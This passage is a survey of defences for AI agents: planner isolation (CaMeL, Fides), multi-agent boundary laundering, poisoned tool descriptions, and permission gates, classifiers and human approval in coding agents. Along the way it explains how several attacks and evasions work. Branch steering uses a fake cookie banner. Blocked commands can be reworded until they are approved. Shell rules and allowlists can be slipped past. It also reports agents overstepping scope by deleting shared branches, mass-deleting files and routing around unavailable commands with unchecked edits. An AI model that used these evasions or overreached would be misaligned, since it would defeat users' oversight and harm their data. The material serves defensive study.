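The design protects *control flow* (which actions run, in what order and under what conditions) by having the planner fix it before any untrusted text enters the system. It protects *data flow* (the values passed to those actions) only where someone has written a policy for it.

*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) turns this into a definition. A system is CaMeL-secure under a set of policies *S* if it keeps to a plan determined by trusted information and enforces *S* on every tool call. If *S* is empty, the system protects only control flow. In the example, the report would then go to the attacker even though the run followed the plan exactly.

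A policy can also cover one argument and miss another. *Architecting Secure AI Agents* (2026) gives the example of a policy that restricts where the recipient's details may come from but not the amount, so an injected instruction can raise the amount. Nikolaou and colleagues write a rule that covers both:

AG(call_send_money ⇒ ¬(recipient_tainted ∨ amount_tainted))

AG means "at every point on every path through the plan", and a *tainted* value is one that came from an untrusted source. CaMeLoT checks such rules before any tool runs. If a plan could break a rule, the checker returns the offending path and the planner tries to repair the plan. This saves work when the problem is late in the plan, whereas CaMeL might investigate a security alert at length before finding that the plan has no approval step for disconnecting the affected computer. CaMeLoT has to treat a loop as if it could run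 any number of times, so it sometimes rejects a safe plan.

Tags follow values from one step to the next, but the pattern of actions can also leak information. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (Tallam and Miller, 2025) describes a loop that fetches a web page as many times as a secret number. No request contains the number, but anyone with the site's access log can count the requests. Costa and colleagues deliberately exclude such leaks from their guarantee. To stop them all, a system would essentially have to forbid publicly visible actions after the agent had read anything confidential.

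### Showing the planner a little more

CaMeL's planner writes the whole program in advance. Fides, which Costa and colleagues built, calls the planner again after each step and hides only the data it needs to hide from it. Each piece of data has one label for whether an outsider could have written it and another for who may read it. If Ann, Bob and Carol may read one document, and Bob, Carol and Dan another, only Bob and Carol may read text made from both. When a tool returns data less trustworthy than what the planner has already seen, Fides replaces that data with a variable name, so the planner might see an email's date but not its body.

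Suppose the user asks Fides to read three emails and create a calendar event if one of them requests a meeting. A planner that sees only variable names can't determine whether to create the event, so Fides asks the quarantined model a yes-or-no question and shows the planner the answer. If the answer is yes, the quarantined model puts the details into another variable, which the planner passes to the calendar tool without seeing its contents. The software permits only two answers, so the email's author can influence the planner's decision by at most one bit. A policy can allow that bit and still block free text from the same email.

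With its policies on, Fides stopped every attack in AgentDojo. It completed 50% of the ordinary tasks with GPT-4o, compared with 42% for the ordinary agent under the same kind of rules. With o1, a stronger reasoning model, its lead grew to 16 percentage points. With the policies off, 21 attacks succeeded because the planner could open the variables and act on their contents.

The zero is partly due to how the researchers labelled the data. They marked a field as untrusted if any of the benchmark's attacks used it. A company has no such list and could easily trust a field that an attacker can write to. The tested version also left out the restricted yes-or-no answers because few of the benchmark's tasks needed them, so the results don't show how well that feature works.

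A single bit can also do a lot of damage if it selects a harmful action. This is a serious problem for agents that operate a screen, because their plans depend on many one-bit answers.

### Plans for a screen that the planner can't see

An agent that uses a screen normally looks at a new screenshot before each click. Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) adapted CaMeL to these agents by having the planner prepare in advance for the different states the screen might be in. As the plan runs, a quarantined vision model describes the screen. A second query checks the description against a condition in the plan, such as "a cookie banner is visible", and the interpreter follows the matching branch.

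Screen plans are much longer than AgentDojo plans. The average screen plan had 41.1 tool calls, 39.7 branches and 213 lines of code, compared with 4.9, 3.7 and 52 for the average AgentDojo plan. Roughly half of a screen plan consists of fallbacks that go unused in any given run.

On OSWorld, a benchmark of tasks in real desktop programs, the isolated agents kept up to 57% of frontier models' performance. That figure comes from 109 tasks that an agent using Claude Sonnet 4.5 could complete without isolation, and a task counted as completed if any of five plans worked. With one plan, the figure was 28.4%. A user would need some way to pick the right plan, since trying all five on a real computer could make unwanted changes. The comparison also favored isolation because the researchers limited the ordinary agent to 15 steps. With that limit, it scored 37.7% on the whole benchmark, against a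 published 58.1% with 50 steps.

Writing the plan only once keeps token use down. The CaMeL version used 1.88 times as many tokens as the undefended agent, while a Fides version used 29.6 times as many because it sent the planner the full history at every step.

Foerster and colleagues also identified an attack they call *branch steering*. Without adding anything to the plan, the attacker deceives the vision model so that the agent takes a branch the planner wrote for a different situation. In their demonstration, an advertisement imitates a cookie banner. Most browsing plans include a step for dismissing such banners, so an attacker can predict it. The vision model mistakes the advertisement for a banner, and the agent clicks through to the attacker's site.

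Data policies help little here. A policy for `send_email` can check the recipient, but a click is only a pair of coordinates, which don't show whether it might log someone in or delete a file. The researchers tried two other checks. The first compared the vision model's answer with the page's code, and it caught simple advertisements but missed ones whose code also imitated a cookie banner. The second used another model to check the answer. It could not reliably separate fake banners from real ones without blocking legitimate work, and altered pixels in an advertisement could get past it even at a very cautious setting.

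Branch steering is still a narrower threat than ordinary prompt injection, because the attacker can use only actions already in the plan. Diverting a bank transfer would take several coordinated deceptions and a good guess at the plan's details, but exploiting a step as routine as dismissing a cookie banner takes only one deception and hardly any knowledge of the task.

### When one agent instructs another

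The boundary between instructions and data can also fail when one agent delegates work to others. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system of three agents, all running CaMeL without data policies, and planted an instruction in its database to email job applicants' details to an outside address. A user asked the orchestrator agent to send Julie a summary of the applicants on Slack. The orchestrator got the applicants' details from a database agent and passed a summary to a notification agent.

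The database agent and the orchestrator treated the planted text as data, and their plans did not change. The orchestrator then included the summary in its message to the notification agent, which treats such messages as requests from its user. The notification agent's planner read the planted instruction as part of the request and wrote a plan with an extra email. The researchers call this *boundary laundering*, because untrusted data becomes a trusted instruction when it passes from one agent to another.

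The proposed remedy, multi-CaMeL, splits each message into an instruction and data. The receiving planner reads the instruction but gets only names for the data. The sender's interpreter rejects any instruction that depends on a tool's output, and the data keeps its tags when it is sent.

They tested five models on a version of AgentDojo that divides the tools among several agents, with 949 attack cases per model in each arrangement. Attacks succeeded in 12.9% of cases without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent and 0.0% with multi-CaMeL. Every successful attack on the individual CaMeL agents involved boundary laundering.

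Results varied widely between models around the 12.9% average. Without CaMeL, attacks succeeded in 36.1% of cases against GPT-4.1, 1.5% against Claude Fable 5 and none against GPT-5.5. On this benchmark, CaMeL could therefore add little or no protection for the newest models. But the benchmark uses a fixed set of attacks, and the researchers warn that attackers who adapt their methods may succeed more often. The stronger argument for CaMeL is that its protection of control flow doesn't depend on a model recognising an attack.

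### What the split costs

Tallam and Miller report that the original CaMeL completed 67% of AgentDojo's tasks. They attribute many of the failures to a default that rejected any call with an argument derived from untrusted data, even when the action was harmless. In passages that Willison quotes, the CaMeL paper claims to have effectively solved AgentDojo with strong security guarantees, but also states that prompt injection is not fully solved. People still have to write and maintain the policies, and frequent requests for approval tire users.

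Later measurements suggest that better planners lose less performance under CaMeL. Peters-Gill and colleagues ran 112 industrial maintenance tasks in which an orchestrator directs four other agents. Putting CaMeL on each agent reduced the success rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models, but by 13.4 points for the two strongest, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. Multi-CaMeL reduced those two models' success rate by less than one further point. Its planners needed the researchers to add the exact output format to every tool's description, though, because a planner has to write code that handles a tool's output before seeing any.

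Separating planning from tool use can make agents less accurate even when nobody is attacking them. *Decoupling Reasoning from Action* compares agents that do both in one context with agents that have a separate context for each role. All of them used GPT-4o and faced between 6 and 25 distractors. The single-context agents scored higher for getting the details of tool calls right (8.08 versus 7.12) and for recognising which steps depended on others (5.95 versus 5.67). But their response times rose by a factor of 3.24 as the number of distractors increased, compared with 1.38 for the separated agents.

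Some loss of accuracy is to be expected when the part that fills in a tool's arguments no longer has all the information the planner had. GPT-4o is also an old model, and the maintenance results suggest that a current one would lose less. Separating the roles is also faster, which gives a developer with many tools a reason to do it apart from security.

### Comparing defences by proof

In *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection*, Dongol (2026) used the proof-checking software Isabelle/HOL to prove or refute the security of 25 small example agents, instead of running a benchmark.

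The criterion compares each agent with an imaginary twin that has the same plan and gate but never follows instructions in untrusted content. The agent is secure if an injection lets the attacker learn nothing about its secrets that they could not also learn by giving the twin some input. For example, an assistant might send its owner's calendar to anyone who requests a meeting. It would pass if an injection made it send the calendar, because the attacker could have got the calendar by requesting a meeting, but would fail if the injection also made it send a password reset code.

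| Design | Result |
|---|---|
| Two models, no tags | Leaks |
| Two models, with a check of tags before each call | Secure, unless the attacker can see refused requests |
| Two models with tags, where the plan branches on a tagged answer | Leaks |
| Special marks around untrusted text, which tell the model not to obey it | Leaks, unless the model always respects the marks |
| Sending tool withdrawn before the first untrusted read | Secure |
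| User approves the exact message | Secure, unless the attacker can see when messages go out |

The first three results match the history of the design. The original pattern leaks data, CaMeL's tags stop that leak, and branching on the quarantined model's output creates another. That output can depend on a secret in the model's input, and the chosen branch can reveal the output.

A design can be judged secure even if its restrictions make it less useful. In Dongol's example, the tagged design refuses even the honest reply, while a gate that lets the user approve an exact message still delivers it. Dongol notes that a gate that refuses everything would also be judged secure. The proofs cover only leaks, so they don't address an injection that makes an agent delete files without revealing anything. They also don't cover systems of several agents.

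### What the planner still trusts

All these guarantees assume that the planner reads no hostile text. Tallam and Miller object that the user's own request may contain text from a phishing message. *Think Twice Before You Act* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examines hostile text in tool descriptions, which a planner has to read to know what it can call. Outside companies write many of these descriptions.

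In one example, a user wants to transfer $5,000 between two accounts. The description of an unrelated backup tool contains an instruction that the agent must email the account information to a specific address before any transfer. The planner adds the email to its plan without ever calling the backup tool. Keeping the planner away from emails and web pages would not help, because the hostile instruction is in a tool description, which the design treats as trusted.

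Shi and colleagues poisoned about 40% of AgentDojo's tools in this way. Attacks still succeeded fairly often against each of five existing defences, which did not include CaMeL or Fides. Their own defence, Tool-Guard, uses what they call *isolated planning*. It keeps the tools in two lists, and the planner proposes a next step from each list separately, so a description in one list can't affect a choice from the other. Before a call runs, Tool-Guard checks that it fits the user's request and that its arguments come from the request or from earlier results. If the call fails this check, its tool moves to the other list and the planner tries again. In the transfer example, the email tool would move away from the poisoned description and remain available for honest use.

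Tool-Guard reduced attack success to a negligible level and used about 1.5 times as many tokens. But all the tools start in the same list, and Tool-Guard separates them only after its check flags a suspicious call. If the check misses the first harmful call, that call runs. The defence therefore depends on recognising the attack, unlike CaMeL's protection of control flow.

### When the document contains the steps

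For some requests, the planner can't write the plan in advance because the steps depend on content the agent hasn't read yet. If a user asks an agent to set up a program by following its README file, for example, the steps are in the file. Costa and colleagues call a task *data-dependent* if no single sequence of actions works for all possible data. They classify 5% of AgentDojo's office tasks and 10% of its travel tasks as data-dependent, compared with about 43% of its Slack tasks and 44% of its banking tasks.

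Many of the banking tasks require the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, such as scheduling a payment. Fides blocked most of these tasks, as its designers intended. Kairos was weakest on the same kind of task, in which the user in effect lets whoever wrote the file do the planning. Provenance labels can't distinguish a genuine step from a planted one when both come from the same file.

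A designer can make some of these tasks safer by limiting the agent to a short list of actions. In Fides, for example, the quarantined model can choose between actions such as scheduling a meeting, sending an out-of-office reply or forwarding the email, so an attacker can influence only which one the agent picks. Foerster and colleagues think that many screen tasks need less improvisation than they seem to and would fit plans with enough prepared branches. But a list works only if the designer foresaw the necessary action, and a list long enough to cover whatever a README might call for would include many harmful ones.

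Fixed plans also fail when nobody is attacking. In the maintenance tasks, agents often found out only after reading a result that they needed to take another action, and their plans had no branch for it. Sometimes an agent couldn't find data for the requested dates and returned data for nearby dates instead. The program that had called the agent then used the wrong data. A planner that could read the reply might have noticed that the dates were wrong.

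*Architecting Secure AI Agents* concludes that general-purpose agents must be able to revise both their plans and their policies as they work. But a revision based on what the agent has read gives an attacker another chance to influence the plan. *Kaer* (2026) introduces a benchmark for this problem, with 14 tasks that require a new plan partway through and 14 attacks aimed at the replanning. In one task, the agent has to run an experiment described in a README and get the experiment's dataset from the web.

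## Who approves an action: people, rules and classifiers

An agent that revises its plan as it works will propose actions nobody foresaw, so something has to decide whether to allow each one before the agent carries it out. In coding agents, this can be the user, a rule written in advance, or a *classifier* (here, a second language model that allows or blocks each proposed action). Most products combine them. Until August 2026, Claude Code by default asked the user to decide. By November, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), interactive sessions on every subscription plan started in *auto mode*, which leaves most of these decisions to a classifier.

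Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) explains the change and reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts, which each request a single action such as running a shell command. But users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents before starting work. Most permission prompts are for safe, routine commands, so the high approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless. To test whether users notice dangerous commands, an experimenter has to plant some.

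### What people stopped

Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor and gave them coding work in a test environment. They knew that someone was evaluating them, but not on what. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Nothing dangerous ran. The testers blocked 143 of the commands (13.6%), and the auto mode classifier blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). The published overlaps give the full breakdown:

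| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

Using a tester as a second check after the classifier would have added very little. The classifier let 116 commands through, and testers stopped six of those. They would have stopped about 16 if their mistakes had been unrelated to the classifier's, so the commands that got past the classifier seem to have been harder for people to stop too.

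Testers blocked about 17% of the planted commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The drop is consistent with people getting tired of prompts, but each tester got only one planted command, so the figures compare different people. Those who reached 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked fastest.

The testers were not working on their own projects and had nothing to lose if a command deleted a database, so developers at their own desks may do better. The comparison also covers only dangerous commands, so it doesn't show how many harmless ones each side would have blocked. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, Willison (2026) accepted that constant prompts don't keep people safe but pointed out that the classifier still missed 11% and asked for more independent confirmation of Anthropic's security claims.

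Academic studies support the finding that many people approve actions without looking. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers, 64% of whom said they often approved at least one type of action without close review. The share was 61% among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code. Developers who had heard of a security or privacy problem with agents were more likely to approve without close review (70%) than those who had not (43%). This may be because heavy users both hear about more problems and approve more actions, although adjusting for usage did not remove the difference.

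People can do much better than 13.6%, however. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven of these went beyond the assigned task, such as reading private messages or buying an airport lounge pass. Participants who decided on every action blocked 59.6% of the overreach, though they had only 18 prompts to answer, all in plain language. They allowed the other 40% partly because they welcomed some of it. For example, 88% let the agent call the airport to confirm a flight.

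The wording of the prompt matters as well. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, give the example of a user who allows an agent to send an auditor summary totals only. Some steps later, the agent asks to send the auditor `report.csv`. The recipient is right and the file name is harmless, but the file contains raw invoice rows. The researchers showed 80 volunteers a mix of safe and unsafe requests in one of four formats:

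| The prompt contained | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| The exact arguments | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| The user's instruction and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, with the consequence spelled out | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

The study was too small to establish that stating the consequence works better than showing the full log, but both led to far fewer unsafe approvals than a short description did. Half of the requests were unsafe, which would keep reviewers alert. The better prompts took twice as long as the short description. At 33 seconds each, 100 prompts would take a developer 55 minutes.

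### A classifier in two stages

Many of Claude Code's actions never reach the classifier. In the design Anthropic described in March 2026, the harness lets the agent read files and edit those inside the project folder without a check. The classifier checks the rest, including shell commands and web requests. It first produces a single yes-or-no token and is instructed to err on the side of blocking. If it decides to block, the same model gets the same input again, with an instruction to reason before deciding.

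Anthropic tested both stages on calls from its employees' work, on actions that had gone further than an employee wanted, and on artificial attempts to steal data:

| | Ordinary calls blocked (of 10,000) | Overeager actions missed (of 52) | Data theft missed (of 1,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage removes about 95% of the false alarms, but it also overturns some correct alarms, so the miss rate for overeager actions rises from 6.6% to 17%. False alarms matter because dangerous calls are rare. If one call in 1,000 were dangerous, 10,000 calls would contain ten dangerous ones. The full classifier would block about eight of them along with 40 harmless calls, so five out of six refusals would be mistakes. An agent can usually find another way to do the task after a mistaken refusal, but a person who saw that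 many false alarms would soon stop reading them.

The harness gives the classifier the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. It removes the agent's explanations, as Fatmi's gate does, because a planner could falsely write that the user had already agreed. It also removes tool results, because injected instructions usually arrive there. When Anthropic put both back, the classifier did worse on the overeager actions. When Anthropic removed the user's messages as well, leaving only the tool calls, the classifier missed the fewest of them but blocked things that users had plainly requested.

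The drawback is that the classifier can't check where a value came from. If the agent cancels job "abc123", the classifier can't tell whether the agent looked up that ID or made it up. Anthropic has since given the classifier some facts from outside the conversation, such as whether a code repository is public. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, tested the classifier with synthetic attacks before and after these changes, and the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. The second round included attacks that Anthropic had never had access to.

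Anthropic also looked at real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. A model graded each one for how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Harm on the scale of deleting rows from a production database, without an explicit request, occurred in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, though, and may have kept manual approval for their riskiest work. The percentages also cover only flagged sessions, so they aren't the rate of harm in ordinary use.

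Prompt injection tests show little about a gate's effect when the model already resists most attacks without it. In tests commissioned by Anthropic, Trajectory Labs tried 72 attacks ten times each, and none succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. But with permission checks off, attacks on Anthropic's latest models succeeded only 0.09% of the time on average, so there were almost no successful attacks for the gate to prevent. The effect is clearer with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Attacks on it succeeded in 19.03% of attempts with full access, and in 5.83% with OpenAI's automatic reviewer on.

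### Five attempts at a 17% miss rate

Suppose an agent attempts five dangerous actions in a session, and the classifier misses each with a probability of 0.17, independently of the others. It blocks all five with a probability of 0.83⁵, or 0.39, so the chance that at least one passes is:

1 − 0.83⁵ ≈ 0.61

The 17% comes from about nine misses among 52 actions. With a sample that small, the true rate could plausibly be between 9% and 30%, which would put the chance of at least one miss in five attempts between about 38% and 83%.

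The attempts are unlikely to be independent. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but treated something in the session as consent. A user who says "clean up the PR" (a pull request, or set of proposed code changes) has not agreed to let the agent overwrite shared history. If the classifier treats that phrase as permission once, it will probably do so again. In the extreme case, where all five attempts get the same verdict, the chance that at least one passes drops to 17%, but the chance that all five pass rises from about one in 7,000 to 17%.

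Some of the variation is random. In *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), Claude Code's classifier judged the same 24 actions in three rounds. All 24 were outside what the user had authorised, but the classifier approved 13 in one round, 10 in another and 16 in the third. An agent that repeats a blocked command may therefore get it approved, and an attacker who rewords it after each refusal may succeed more often.

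For this reason, auto mode returns to manual approval by the user after the classifier blocks three actions in a row or 20 in a session. If the agent makes several dangerous attempts in a row and the classifier has an 83% chance of blocking each one, the chance that at least one gets through before the three-block limit is 1 − 0.83³, or about 43%.

### When the request is vague

Auto mode does much worse when the user hasn't said exactly what the agent may touch. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports the first independent test, which used 128 deliberately ambiguous tasks such as clearing out old files. Auto mode let through 81% of the actions that went beyond the user's authority. Of the 253 actions that changed something, 93 were edits to files inside the project, which auto mode doesn't send to the classifier. Agents often made these unchecked edits to get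 the same effect as a command that wasn't available. The classifier missed 70.3% of the unauthorised actions it did check and blocked 31.9% of the legitimate ones. Ji and colleagues attribute the gap between their result and Anthropic's 17% to the different workload.

Yang and colleagues used the same tasks in November 2026 to test Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Alibaba's Qwen Code. Claude Code's gate approved 54% of the out-of-scope actions, Codex's approved 93% and Qwen Code's approved 80%. In one task, the user asks the agent to delete old files belonging to a range of tickets. Under the benchmark's rules, the agent may delete only the user's own files, but the request doesn't mention this. Of the 143 out-of-scope actions, 132 broke restrictions like this one, which appeared in neither the request nor any earlier tool output. A careful human reviewer with the same information could also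 have approved such actions.

The researchers then added a sentence stating the permitted scope and submitted the same actions again:

| | Out-of-scope actions approved | With scope stated | Authorised actions blocked | With scope stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% | 8% | 42% | 2% |
| Codex | 92% | 20–26% | 10% | 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% | 20% | 29% | 2% |

The sentence helped the planners even more than it helped the gates. When the agents received the sentence at the start, they proposed no out-of-scope actions in 384 runs. However, the sentences came from the benchmark's answer key, and real users would leave things out of theirs.

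Once the scope was explicit, withholding tool results from the classifiers made them miss many more out-of-scope cancellations. A command to cancel a job contains only the job's number, and the owner's name is in the output of an earlier lookup. When the researchers ran the same procedure with nine models, the classifiers missed 60% of out-of-scope cancellations without those outputs and 4% with them. None of the outputs contained an injected instruction, so the test doesn't show whether the protection against injection justifies the additional misses.

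Using a stronger model did not reduce the number of misses for Codex or Qwen Code. For Claude Code, misses fell from ten out of 24 to one, but only because Claude Opus 5.5 refused to answer any of the second-stage requests, and Claude Code blocks an action when it gets no answer.

*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports quite different results from OpenAI's own tests of Codex, whose reviewer denied 90.3% of synthetic overeager actions. Those actions included weakening security settings, which is easier to recognise as dangerous than deleting a colleague's files, so the miss rate is hard to interpret without a description of the actions tested. The reviewer has also changed models since.

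In OpenAI's illustration of 10,000 Codex actions, 9,280 stay inside a sandbox and need no approval. An automated reviewer approves 713 of the other 720 and denies seven. The agent finds a safer way in four of the denied cases and stops to ask the user in three. Manual approval would have interrupted the user 720 times. Trębacz and colleagues warn that the reviewer does not guarantee security, and that a model hiding its intentions could submit a harmless-looking request or do damage inside the sandbox.

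### Rules that open the gate

Written rules apply the same way every time, while human reviewers get tired. But people write many of the rules for coding agents to stop the approval prompts. By June 2026, according to Anthropic, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had created a rule allowing some shell commands without a prompt. 5% allowed any command, and another 43% had rules such as `Bash(python:*)`, which allows every command that begins with "python". Because Python can run any program, such a rule is nearly as permissive as allowing every command. Permission checks were off from the start in 25% of interactive sessions.

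Trębacz and colleagues found that a sizeable minority of OpenAI's own staff had the same Python rule. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports about agents and users' files. Problems with user review were a factor in 105 of them, including 80 in which the user had approved actions automatically and 31 in which the prompt was uninformative, such as a bare `python3 setup.py`. While auto mode is on, Claude Code suspends rules as broad as the Python one so that the classifier still checks the commands they cover.

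Factory workers defeat machine guards for much the same reason, on an estimated 27% of machines in the German survey. That figure isn't comparable with the 25%, because one is an estimate about machines and the other a count of sessions. Bridging an interlock also breaks workplace rules, while the vendor supplies a setting for turning off permission checks, and a user may do so inside a sandbox where the agent can cause little damage. The biggest difference is that a worker who bridges an interlock loses a safeguard that works, while a user who would have approved nearly every prompt anyway loses much less.

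Developers often write prohibitions in a text file that the agent reads, where they are only instructions to the planner. *When "Do Not" Is Not Deny* (2026) examined how many of these security rules Claude Code's built-in controls could enforce. An automated count put the share at 16.6%, and comparison with human labels suggested that the true share was lower. A permission rule can block a command or a folder, but it can't enforce "never commit secrets", which depends on what is in the file.

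Yan tested a simpler kind of rule. One group of participants chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four consequences: spending money, sending information, deleting something and reading private data. They chose "ask" for 81% of the rules, which postponed most decisions until the agent was running. They then approved 67% of the overreach they were asked about, compared with 40% among people who had no rules and decided on everything. They may have assumed that the remaining requests were safe because they had already set rules. Overall, this group blocked about 20 percentage points less overreach than the group without rules.

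### Plans and irreversible actions

The case for human approval is strongest for plans. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* describes Plan Mode, in which Claude sets out its intended steps and the user can edit or reject them before anything happens. The user makes one decision instead of dozens of small ones, and makes it while already thinking about the task. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), a survey of approval designs, also finds that plans give people more information to judge by than the single-line commands in most approval prompts. The user can easily add a limit to a plan, such as "only my own files", and this kind of instruction worked very well in Yang and colleagues' tests.

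A 39% rejection rate shows that people read plans, but it doesn't show whether they catch dangerous ones. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 65% of developers said they stepped in because an agent had misunderstood the task or was heading the wrong way, and only 34% because it was about to run a risky command. Even with an approved plan, a gate still has to check each call, because agents don't always follow their plans.

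People could also decide whether to allow the few actions that are irreversible. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined nearly a million tool calls by its customers' agents and found that only 0.8% appeared irreversible. At that rate, an agent that makes 250 calls would interrupt its user about twice, and the user could spend half a minute on each decision. However, Claude made these classifications, and a gate would have to identify irreversible actions before they run. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026), based on 18 interviews and a survey of 115 practitioners, recommends that approval prompts show more clearly whether an action can be reversed.

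Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. This advice is compatible with the 13.6% figure, because the testers faced a stream of routine prompts rather than one important decision. But reducing the number of prompts may not be enough. In another of Yan's groups, a model handled eight of the 18 actions and referred the other ten to the participant, including all seven cases of overreach. Participants still blocked only 53.9% of the overreach. The prompt described the action neutrally and made no recommendation. Hossain and colleagues suggest that when a gate can't decide, it should pass the action to a person and list the missing evidence.

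Reviewing an agent's work only at the end is a weak substitute for approving its actions beforehand. According to *When Should Users Check?* (2025), most agents at the time ran a task from start to finish and let the user inspect only the result. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 participants ran tests and inspected an agent's output, but never produced the evidence that would have exposed a hidden defect. They were about as confident on tasks where they missed defects as on those where they found them. Participants in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) missed small but important errors even when they had a record of the agent's steps.

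Experienced users tend to supervise by watching the agent and interrupting it, rather than by approving each action. Anthropic found that new users of Claude Code approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. But the experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Watching and interrupting can keep a long task from going in the wrong direction, but it is too slow to stop a deletion.

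## Where today's agents join planning and action again

Today's coding agents generally have a gate between the model and its tools, but they also have features that let the planner reach an effector by another route, or that hide a call's effect from the gate. General-purpose shells and screen control make it hard to determine what a call will do. Stored passwords can let the planner bypass the gate. Some effects appear only after the gate's decision, some instructions reach a sub-agent as if the user had written them, and some agents can edit their own permissions.

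### Where the permissions are

Codex relies first on a sandbox, which the operating system enforces on a user's own machine. By default, according to OpenAI, commands have no network access and can write only inside the active workspace. A command that needs more access goes to the user or an automatic reviewer. OpenAI calls using the automatic reviewer "a reviewer swap, not a permission grant", because it leaves the sandbox unchanged. OpenAI's *Permissions* lists a profile that allows only reading files and another, named `:danger-full-access`, that removes the local sandbox.

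Claude Code relies more on judging each action before it runs, and its sandbox is optional. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* describes six modes. In Manual mode, only reads run without asking the user. The `bypassPermissions` mode allows nearly everything and is meant for isolated containers. The harness enforces these permissions, so asking Claude in the chat to change the mode has no effect.

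OpenClaw is an open-source personal assistant that people message through apps such as WhatsApp and Telegram. Its central program, the *gateway*, holds the credentials and the policy. According to OpenClaw's *The trust boundary*, sandboxing is off by default, and commands run on the gateway's machine without approval prompts. This setup is meant for one trusted operator, and companies that want isolation have to configure it.

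### One tool that can do almost anything

A shell runs any command the user could type, so an agent with permission to use it can do almost anything on the computer. The gate has to infer a command's effect from its text, although the same command can be written in many ways.

Claude Code splits a chain of commands into its parts and checks each one. It asks the user when a command can't be parsed or is longer than 10,000 characters. But a rule that refuses commands beginning with `git push` doesn't block a push with an option between `git` and `push`. Anthropic warns that a shell rule "isn't a security boundary around the program" and recommends the sandbox for limits that have to hold.

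Suwansathit, Zhang and Gu (2026), in *A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework*, classified 470 security advisories filed against OpenClaw between January 31 and April 15, 2026. Of these, 77 (16.4%) concerned the component that checks commands. Most of those resulted from the assumption that software can identify a command by analysing its text. The advisories are reports of flaws, not attacks, and OpenClaw's sudden popularity attracted many researchers, so the total doesn't show that OpenClaw is less safe than products whose code is secret.

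Commercial products have had the same flaw. *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems* (Eykholt, Kirat and colleagues, 2026) describes IBM's 2025 tests of two proprietary agents. One of them fixed bugs that people had reported on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Its developers let it run only a list of shell commands that were common in benchmark runs. They left out dangerous commands such as `rm`, which deletes files, and banned risky options. But two of the permitted programs had little-known features that could start other programs, so an outsider who could only file a bug report could run any command on the company's server. From there, the testers reached storage containing copies of other repositories.

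The gate failed the third condition for containment because it could not distinguish harmful commands from harmless ones. Human review didn't help either. A developer had to tag a report before the agent would work on it, and the development team treated the tag as consent to "any and all actions". But the testers could hide instructions in the report that the agent received but the developer couldn't see on screen.

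The deleted branches in Anthropic's incident log are another case where the third condition failed, since the same shell can delete both local and shared branches. In a later case, Anthropic says its classifier stopped a command that would have killed processes across about 2,000 pods (groups of containers), along with deletions that would have ended training jobs on hundreds of GPUs. The planner needed no special tool for any of these commands.

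A command's text may also not show which files it will affect. TechRadar's *48,000 files deleted in 103 seconds* reports an allegation that Claude Code destroyed a developer's work at about 470 files per second, too fast for anyone to interrupt. SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions* attributes the loss to junctions, which are links from one folder to another. Checking only the command's text can't show where such links lead, but the operating system resolves them, so a sandbox that limits writes to the project folder should block deletions outside it.

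The stricter fix is to replace the shell with a few narrow commands. In Anthropic's example for automated testing, the agent may only read files and run `npm test`, which starts a project's tests. This works because the agent can't edit files. If it could, it could put any command into the tests, and permission to run them would again let it do almost anything.

Both repairs make the agent less useful. An agent limited to running tests can't fix the bug it finds. An agent in a sandbox can do more, but Anthropic notes that users have to configure each new capability and that anything requiring the network or the host machine breaks the isolation. Installing a software library, for example, usually requires a download. Codex users can write rules that let particular commands run outside the sandbox. OpenAI recommends this over expanding access broadly, but the rules again depend on how a command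 begins.

### Clicks without a fixed meaning

A call such as "click at 640, 410" might close a notice on one page and confirm a payment on another, so a gate that receives only the coordinates can't meet the third condition. The page can also change between the screenshot and the click. An attacker can deceive a gate that also receives the screenshot, much as branch steering deceives a vision model.

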